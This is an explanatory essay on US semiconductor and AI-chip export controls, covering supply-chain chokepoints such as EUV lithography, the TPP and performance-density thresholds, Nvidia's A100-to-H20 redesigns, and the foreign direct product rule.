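# Semiconductor and advanced chip export controls as a case study in governing emerging dual-use technology

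## What the chip controls are and what they are meant to do

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that restrict who may buy advanced computer chips and the machines, software and know-how for making them. For years the United States used such rules mainly against particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 it extended them to China as a whole, to keep the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the means of producing them, out of the country. Some allied governments followed with similar rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls and has revised them repeatedly, most recently in November 2026.

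### Dual use and denial

Advanced chips are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military or other security uses. A government worried about such a technology can regulate how people use it or try to keep certain actors from obtaining it. The second approach is usually called denial, and the chip controls apply it on a large scale.

AI chips are a hard case for export controls because almost nothing in the hardware is specific to one use. They multiply large tables of numbers very fast, and training a model consists mostly of that, whether the model is a chatbot or picks out targets in radar data. A weather service can run forecasts on the same chip, and the owner can switch between these jobs by loading different software. The chip's internal design also does little to separate military from civilian uses. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau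 of Industry and Security rule that first applied the chip controls to the whole of China, gives the example of a new transistor design called gate-all-around. It allows chips to run 50 per cent faster than an older type and also makes them resistant to radiation, which is as useful in a communications satellite as in a military one.

Older American controls often regulated how a technology was used. The rules on what US citizens and companies may do to help foreign weapons programmes, for instance, generally applied only when the person knew that the work contributed to a forbidden use. BIS argued in 2022 that such knowledge had become hard to obtain because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers separating civilian research and commerce from the armed forces and defence industry. It therefore required a licence for helping China make the most advanced chips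 even where the American supplier cannot determine what the chips are for. The difficulty of knowing the end use is the central argument for denial in the chip case. The drawback is that a Chinese hospital that wants the best chips faces the same restriction as a missile laboratory.

Exceptions by use are narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on renting chips abroad, exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a customer. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat.

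### How an AI chip comes to exist

A chip starts as a design. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD in the United States, or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon in China, plan how to arrange tens of billions of transistors (microscopic switches) on a piece of silicon about the size of a postage stamp. Nobody can do that by hand, so designers depend on specialised software. Most of these companies own no factory, so they send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is China's most advanced.

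The foundry builds up the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new controls that December on types of machine that roughly cover the main steps. Deposition tools lay down a thin film of material. Lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, and etching tools remove the material the pattern leaves exposed. Ion implanters shoot in atoms that change how the silicon conducts, annealing tools heat the wafer to repair the resulting damage, and other machines clean and measure it. The wafer goes through these steps many times, and an error in one layer can ruin the chip.

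Lithography limits how small a chip's pattern can be. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print much finer lines in a single pass. A foundry can print finer patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes more work and spoils more chips.

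A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once described a real dimension on the chip and is now only a label, though a smaller number still means that more transistors fit in the same area. BIS explained in the 2022 rule that nodes matter because chips made at more advanced ones calculate faster, store more and waste less energy.

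A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. AI chips therefore sit next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. A packaging company, or a packaging line at the foundry, mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base and seals them into one component. Server makers put several of these components, often eight, into one machine, and a data centre operator wires thousands of machines together. A customer in another country can then rent time on the chips over a network, which is called remote access.

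Export controls can deny access at any of these stages. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists three strategic goals behind the October 2022 rule, each aimed one step further back in the supply chain. The Biden administration wanted to cut China off from high-end chips, from the design tools and machines it could use to make such chips itself, and from the Western components it could use to build such machines. Some of these goods are easier to police than others. Chipmaking machines are heavy, ship in small lots and need expert installation, whereas chips are made by the million and fit in a pocket, and design software can cross a border unnoticed.

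### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal basis for the chip controls, and the Export Administration Regulations set out the detailed rules. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the purpose, and any one of these can be enough to trigger the requirement.

BIS lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List. In October 2022 it added an entry for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them, each defined by performance thresholds. Whether an entry restricts an export depends on the destination. In 2022 the chip entries required a licence for China. The requirement now covers more destinations, and the most important country group for the chip rules is D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that D:5 covers the countries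 under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong, and that the rules usually name Macau alongside it.

Controls on the buyer work through the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Each entry states which goods the requirement covers, and these can include goods outside the catalogue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, explains how names are added and removed. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. For Huawei, the notice required a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, with a presumption that officials would refuse. Controls on end use apply whoever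 the buyer is. The 2022 rule, for instance, required a licence for many otherwise ordinary items if they were going into a supercomputer in China.

An export licence is permission for a particular export, so a licence requirement amounts to a ban only if officials normally refuse. Whether they do depends on the review policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also puts in writing. Applicants should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review". The review policy can matter more than the list of controlled items. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for Nvidia's H200, an AI chip one generation behind the company's best at the time. But it moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers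 in China, subject to conditions, which made legal sales possible.

Violators risk prison, fines and the loss of the right to export, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Export controls can cover intangible products such as AI models too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

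### The main steps, 2019 to 2026

- 16 May 2019: the Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, citing an indictment for breaking US sanctions on Iran.
- 7 October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment going to any buyer in China, mostly with a presumption of denial.
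- 17 October 2023: BIS extended the controls to more chips and more countries and closed loopholes in the first version, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
- 2 December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and 140 organisations to the Entity List.
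- 15 January 2025: in the Biden administration's last days the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the weights (the learned numbers) of certain closed AI models.
- May and November 2025: the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and on 10 November, as the Federal Register (2025) records, it suspended for a year a September rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries.
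- 15 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way to case-by-case sales of H200-class chips to China.
- 19 November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security brought large-scale remote access by Chinese-owned companies under the licence requirement, added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

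Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Most of these entries fit that trend, but in January 2026 the same agency loosened its rules for chips more capable than many it had spent three years keeping out of China.

### What would count as success

American officials have given several reasons for the controls. In the October 2022 rule, BIS mostly cited the ways China was using advanced computing: military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of its own citizens. BIS controlled supercomputers separately because weapons designers use them to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. But BIS also wrote that the ability to produce advanced chips within China would itself be contrary to American interests, which is an objection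 to the capability, whatever its use.

Three weeks before that rule, President Biden's national security adviser had described a broader aim. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He spoke about American superiority in general and hardly discussed particular weapons.

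At least four tests of success follow from these and later statements, and the same facts can pass one and fail another.

The strictest test of the controls is whether they completely stop the activity they target. When BIS enlarged the Entity List in December 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, said the purpose was "to stop PRC [People's Republic of China] companies from leveraging U.S. technology" to make advanced chips at home. If that is taken literally, the policy fails as soon as one Chinese foundry makes advanced chips on American machines. The test may be even harder to pass for military uses, because a weapons laboratory probably needs far fewer chips than a company that trains leading AI models, and a small leak could supply it. Few controls on any widely traded product would pass this test, and a control that fails it may still have been worth having.

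The same December 2024 announcement gives "slowing" China's development of advanced AI as one of two primary objectives, the other being to impair the growth of its own chip industry. Slowing China is easier than stopping it but harder to verify, because verifying it requires an estimate of where China would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe. Analysts at CSIS call the controls "at best a short-term palliative", arguing that they set China back only briefly and spurred it to build its own industry. That criticism is damning if the controls were meant to stop China, but it describes a partial success if they were meant to delay it. The remaining questions are then how long the delay lasted and what the United States did with it.

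Sullivan also said that export controls could be used to "impose costs on adversaries" as well as for prevention, citing allied technology restrictions that he said had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Imposing costs is the easiest of the tests to pass, because almost any control with some enforcement makes the buyer pay more or accept something worse. Higher Chinese costs are therefore weak evidence that the policy works unless someone compares them with the costs to American and allied firms.

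The last test is the relative lead, and the official position on it has changed. Sullivan wanted the gap to be as wide as possible, and by that standard every good chip sold to China is a loss. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security spoke of maintaining American "technological superiority" and set conditions meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. One condition caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. By this standard, the United States can sell China many chips and the policy can still succeed, provided the United States has more.

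The tests can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that without controls China would have 100 units of AI computing and the United States 200. If controls reduce China's total to 60 and leave the American total at 200, they have slowed China without stopping it, and the American lead has grown from 2:1 to more than 3:1. Now suppose that American chipmakers also lose the Chinese revenue that paid for part of their research, and as a result can supply only 110 units at home. The controls have slowed China by the same amount, but the American lead has shrunk to about 1.8:1. Much of the dispute over chip sales to China is about which case is closer to the truth.

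The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds to the protection of sensitive technology a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commerce. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence" and does not refer to anything more advanced.) Adoption means market share, which none of the four tests measures, and a rule that makes American chips harder to buy in Malaysia or Brazil can hinder adoption.

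## Why a concentrated supply chain makes control possible

All of these aims depend on the United States being able to keep chips from buyers who want them and can pay. No government could do this for most goods. If Washington banned the sale of steel to China, Chinese builders would buy it elsewhere, and a ban on a published algorithm would fail even faster because anyone can copy it. Advanced chips are easier to withhold because they are hard to copy and few companies make them.

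### What makes a technology deniable

A government has the best chance of denying a technology that meets six conditions:

- It is physical, so supplying it means moving an object or giving someone access to one.
- Officials can count it, so a rule can set a limit and an inspector can check it.
- It is costly, so there are few buyers and a smuggler needs a lot of capital.
- Few firms make it, so officials can watch every seller.
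- It is slow to copy, so a refused buyer cannot soon make its own.
- It is useful only in large numbers, so a small leak does little harm.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known version of this argument for AI. It compares computing power with the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) and attributes four properties to it.

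Computing power is detectable, because training and running leading models takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two customers also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Published algorithms are not excludable, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

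Computing power is quantifiable, since anyone can count chips and measure their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of the talent of a country's researchers. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four properties they assess, and data and algorithms "high" on none. These ratings are judgements, but the contrast with algorithms is hard to dispute.

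Excludability is of limited use for export control because the power to exclude belongs to whoever possesses the chip. Once a chip is in a Chinese server room, its owner there decides who uses it. The exporting government therefore has to act before the sale, so control depends heavily on there being few sellers.

The condition about large numbers also holds only for some uses. Sastry and colleagues concede that controlling computing power does little about small, specialised systems, such as military AI.

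### Seeing flows and cutting them

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives a general theory of how a government can exploit such an industry. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and large firms gain from their scale, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to make money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other countries. Many earlier scholars had argued instead that global trade spreads power, because countries that depend on each other can all hurt each other.

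A state that controls a hub can use it in two ways. Under the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person can observe everyone else, it sees who is dealing with whom. Under the "chokepoint effect", it cuts an adversary off from the hub.

A state can control a hub within its reach only if it also has laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operators to comply. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages among some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies had the legal means both to obtain its records and to shut banks out, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States gathered vast amounts of information from American companies but lacked the institutions to make those companies cut off other countries. The oil market gives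 states less power to gather information or cut others off, because it has too many sellers for a single point of control.

In the chip industry, the United States has the necessary institutions. A licence application shows BIS who wants to buy what, and a refusal stops the sale. Jurisdiction is harder because several of the most important hubs are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Farrell and Newman expect states in that position to need one another's cooperation.

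"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) takes its two main cases from finance and the internet, and chips differ from both in why customers depend on a dominant supplier. Banks use SWIFT largely because other banks do, so a rival service would have to persuade thousands of them to switch. Chipmakers buy from a dominant toolmaker because it makes the only machines that work. Building a rival machine takes engineering more than coordination, and a single government can pay for engineering. Chip chokepoints are therefore probably harder to get around than financial ones in the first years, but more vulnerable to a rich state that is willing to wait.

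### The supply chain, stage by stage

Making a chip can take more than 1,000 process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A single missing input can halt production, so a government can restrict chipmaking without controlling the whole supply chain.

The memory shares in the table come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the foundry shares come from a separate Counterpoint tracker. The chip design figure is older and comes from Sastry and colleagues.

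| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home countries | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Sole supplier |
| Foundry services, all nodes | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 73%, 7% and 5% (first quarter of 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | A few large firms lead |
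| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | Three firms lead |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 90% of data-centre graphics processors (2023) |

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Its 73 per cent covers all foundry work, including cheap chips on old nodes. Sastry and colleagues report that at 10 nm and below it had about 90 per cent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts only 44 per cent for TSMC in 2026, under a broader definition that includes companies that make chips of their own design. TSMC also has some competition at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third.

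The number of suppliers matters less for export control than it would for a competition authority, and less than the number of governments that have to agree. Three suppliers can deny a customer as effectively as one if all three obey the rules, and these three are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. SMIC is the exception among the large foundries because it answers to the Chinese government.

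The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is similarly concentrated. South Korean and American firms still supplied practically the whole market after a year in which SK Hynix's share fell from 64 to 50 per cent and Samsung's more than doubled. Control over DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built, is less secure. China's CXMT had 10 per cent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. Stacking DRAM into HBM is difficult, but a firm that makes DRAM on this scale has already taken one of the main steps towards producing HBM.

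American and Japanese firms sell competing etching and deposition machines. A control by one country alone would encourage backfilling, in which a supplier elsewhere makes the sales that the control forbids. Design software comes from even fewer firms, but it fails the first condition because it is not physical. Its makers still have some leverage over customers because pirated copies do not come with updates or technical support.

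Chip design probably gives Washington less leverage than any other stage of the supply chain, despite Nvidia's huge share of the market for graphics processors. That share excludes the AI chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, and Chinese firms can design capable AI chips too. But Chinese firms have trouble finding an advanced foundry and enough HBM, so Nvidia's dominance gives Washington leverage mainly because other stages are hard to replace.

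### Why an EUV machine is hard to copy

The extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is the clearest chokepoint in the chain. Sastry and colleagues estimate that it took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

One difficulty is producing the light. The machine shoots tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber every second. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off light at the right wavelength. The process has to run reliably for months in a factory, which is much harder than making it work once in a laboratory.

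The light is then hard to direct, because air and glass absorb it. It has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Even a very good mirror for this wavelength reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so just under 3 per cent remains after ten mirrors (0.7 to the power of 10). A copy of the machine with mirrors that reflected 65 per cent would deliver less than half as much light to the wafer and print chips more slowly. Small shortcomings in each part therefore combine to make a machine that few chipmakers would want.

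ASML could not build the machine alone. It relies on the German companies Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. A post on longform.social about ASML's annual report describes Carl Zeiss SMT as the company's only supplier of optical modules. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers and €4.7 billion in research spending for the year. An imitator would have to replace ASML's specialised suppliers, many of which are also subject to export controls.

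A rival can steal blueprints quickly, but blueprints alone are not enough. Engineers learn how to polish a mirror or trace a fault partly from years of failed attempts, and they never write much of this knowledge down. The rival must therefore hire the people who have it or repeat many of their failures.

A newcomer with a working prototype would still have to produce machines in large numbers. heise online's *Lithography systems* explains that ASML can raise production only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to expand capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, while customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. If the only company with a proven design needs two years to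 expand capacity by about 70 per cent, a newcomer is unlikely to equip a whole industry soon after building its first working machine.

An imitator has some advantages over the inventor. It knows that the design works, it can recruit the inventor's former employees, and a state that funds it may accept a slow, expensive machine that no commercial buyer would. China's EUV project has all of these advantages, so the original development time is a poor guide to how long a copy will take. A chipmaker may also do without EUV and use repeated DUV exposures instead, though this is less efficient.

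### Where the argument weakens

Control gets harder as goods move down the supply chain. ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, including used ones, at an average of roughly €70 million each (ASML, 2026), few enough that an agency could keep a file on every one. The machines also depend on ASML for service and upgrades, which brought in a quarter of its revenue that year, so a government that can stop the servicing keeps some leverage after the sale. Chips need far less support after the sale, and once distributors and server makers have resold them, the number of possible sellers grows from three or four to thousands.

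Even when production is concentrated in one company, officials can learn from it only what it knows. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets (parts of a larger processor) for its AI chips. TSMC knew about every order but did not know that the customer was Huawei.

A chokepoint also tends to lose value with use, because each use gives the target and others a reason to invest in ways around it. Farrell and Newman cite Germany, which tried to develop wireless communication when Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables. They also report that the initial American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that a system of control built on concentrated manufacturing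 depends on a condition it cannot control. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country, while very lax ones allow persistent evasion.

How much this counts against using a chokepoint depends on what the target would have done without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the ZTE affair. If it was going to build its own supply chain anyway, the American advantage was already shrinking, and holding back would have wasted it. If the controls turned a half-hearted programme into a national priority, they used up an advantage that might have lasted much longer. Market shares are inconclusive. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 65 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 73 per cent in early 2026, while SMIC's slipped from 6 to 5 per cent. But the AI boom inflated TSMC's revenue,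 SMIC's sales also reached a record, and China's CXMT has gained ground in memory chips.

The companies at a chokepoint bear much of the cost of export controls, so they lobby against them. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the MATCH Act, a proposal in the US Congress for tighter limits on selling DUV machines to China, would speed up China's development of competing tools. Zhang (2026) reported this in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cited Reuters. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales, or €7 billion to €8 billion based on the annual revenue forecast of €36 billion to €40 billion that heise online gave earlier in the year. Dassen has an obvious interest in arguing against the restrictions, but Farrell and Newman also predict that a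 country targeted by such controls will speed up work on its own alternatives.

Allied governments hear these complaints too, and they have more power to act on them than China does. Farrell and Newman think America's allies are the most likely to weaken its hold on a network, because they control some of the hubs or could credibly build alternatives.

Restricting trade can also make it harder to monitor. CSIS notes that toolmakers and chip companies with a smaller presence in China are reportedly less able to follow what its industry is doing. A government that uses the chokepoint effect therefore loses part of the panopticon effect, including some of the information it needs to judge how quickly China is catching up.

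## How the rules define a controlled chip and reach factories abroad

An export rule for chips needs a definition that a shipping clerk can check against a datasheet, because exporters cannot comply with a ban on "advanced" chips if the term is left to officials' judgment. It also needs some legal authority over factories in Taiwan and South Korea, where most advanced chips are made.

### The two measures

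Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List defines a controlled chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the full entry as it stood that February. BIS has since amended the related licensing rules several times, but Morrison Foerster's overview of the November 2026 rule lists no change to the performance thresholds.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

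TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, an exporter multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the inputs.

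Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula compensates by multiplying speed by bit length. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, which both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Manufacturers advertise a faster speed for "sparse" tables, in which the chip can skip many of the numbers, but the formula uses only the ordinary "dense" speed.

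The other measure relates that arithmetic to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use for advanced chips. A designer therefore cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap dies with older, planar transistors to the package.

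A chip falls under the entry if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Dividing the TPP by the chip's die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19.4, which would also bring it under control.

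The H20, which Nvidia made for China from the same silicon, performs about 296 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9. That density is high enough for the 2,400 row, but the TPP is 32 points too low, so another four trillion operations per second would have made the H20 a controlled chip. It also meets the last row's TPP threshold but not its density threshold of 3.2.

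The density test exists because buyers can combine small chips. If a company cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate product, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the main threshold, and customers could buy four times as many. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so it would remain controlled. Nvidia lowered the H20's density by keeping the large die and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. This is an expensive way to comply, since Nvidia has to use a full-sized advanced die to provide about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

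### From the A100 to the H20

The first restriction applied to named products. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, according to a timeline by Gamers Nexus, a site that reviews computer hardware. Nvidia warned investors that up to $400 million of expected sales that quarter were uncertain.

The October 2022 rule used numerical thresholds instead of names. To be controlled, a chip had to reach 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 barely met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a critique of hardware thresholds from the University of California, Berkeley, gives its speed as 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes a TPP of 4,992.

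The rule covered only chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast connections, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the connections. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections and the same arithmetic speed.

BIS had a sensible reason to consider the links between chips. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and slow links can leave the processors waiting. How long they wait depends on how engineers divide the work, and engineers can often have chips calculate while data is still travelling. Gupta and colleagues argue that the link threshold did not properly account for the models that people could train on chips below it.

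In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old tests with the simplified paragraphs .a and .b. The new rules no longer tested link speed, so the A800 and H800 exceeded the limit on computing performance alone. Nvidia then responded with the H20. The table gives approximate figures for the data-centre versions of the chips with the fastest links.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
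|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20 got its fast links back, since BIS no longer measured them, and its memory was faster than the H100's.

The 2023 limits were far more restrictive than the 2022 ones, even though Nvidia found a product to sell under each. Good engineers could partly work around what the H800 lost under the 2022 limits, but the H20, sold under the 2023 limits, had about 85 per cent less arithmetic performance than the H100, which is much harder to make up in software. People often describe the two redesigns as repeated evasion, which overlooks this difference.

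Gupta and colleagues are more critical of the 2023 threshold. They point out that the Chinese technology company Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model when it was released in November 2024, and Tencent's documentation confirms this. They also say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, which cannot be right for peak arithmetic. The Tencent case shows that companies can train a strong model on chips below the threshold, but matching the peak arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s would take about 6,700 H20s, along with extra electricity, space and networking.

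### Why memory matters for running a model

Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic for each number the chip fetches from memory. Running a finished model to produce text often takes less, and the H20 is good at this kind of work.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can write at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 57 tokens.

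Arithmetic speed hardly limits either chip here. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations, so the H20 can do enough arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens per second and the H100 enough for about 14,000. Both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory, though the H20 waits less than the H100.

The comparison changes when a chip serves many users together, because it can read the weights once and use them for everybody. On these figures the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 and, with enough users, can produce almost seven times as much. These figures leave out the memory that each conversation takes up, which the chip must read separately, so long conversations favour the H20 with its faster memory. The H20 also has more memory, which Gupta and colleagues give as 96 gigabytes,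 against 80 for the common version of the H100.

So the H20 was poor for training models but good for many kinds of work running trained ones. This mattered more by 2025 than in 2022, when training dominated the policy debate, because developers had since built models that write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. TPP still measured arithmetic performance accurately, but it had become a worse guide to what a buyer could do with the chip.

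In a July 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed any chip that Chinese companies could make, particularly in its HBM. The committee had supported a ban on the H20, so it had reason to stress the chip's strengths, but the bandwidth figures support its claim about memory.

A letter to the Commerce Secretary published by the Senate Banking Committee said it was inconsistent that the Biden administration had barred exports of HBM to China in December 2024 but left the H20 unrestricted. This could happen because paragraph .c of 3A090 controls memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, but exempts packages that combine HBM with a logic chip if their main function is processing. Chinese companies could therefore still buy HBM stacks attached to an H20,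 though not separately.

The Trump administration closed the gap in April 2025 without changing the thresholds. It told Nvidia that the company needed a licence for the H20 and for "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The government later approved limited sales.

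### Reaching a factory in Taiwan

American export law plainly covers a chip that leaves California. It reaches goods made abroad mainly in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is subject to US export rules if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent but 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. The foreign direct product rule can cover an item with no American parts if its maker used American technology or software to produce it, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of American technology.

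Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and sends the design to a foundry in Taiwan, which makes the chip on machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. The machines don't count towards the American share of the chip's value, which may be zero, so the de minimis rule does not apply. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, the foundry needs a licence from the US government to ship the chip to Shanghai, because the chip exceeds the 4,800 threshold, was made with American equipment and is going to a customer in China. The foundry needs this licence even though no American company is a party to the sale.

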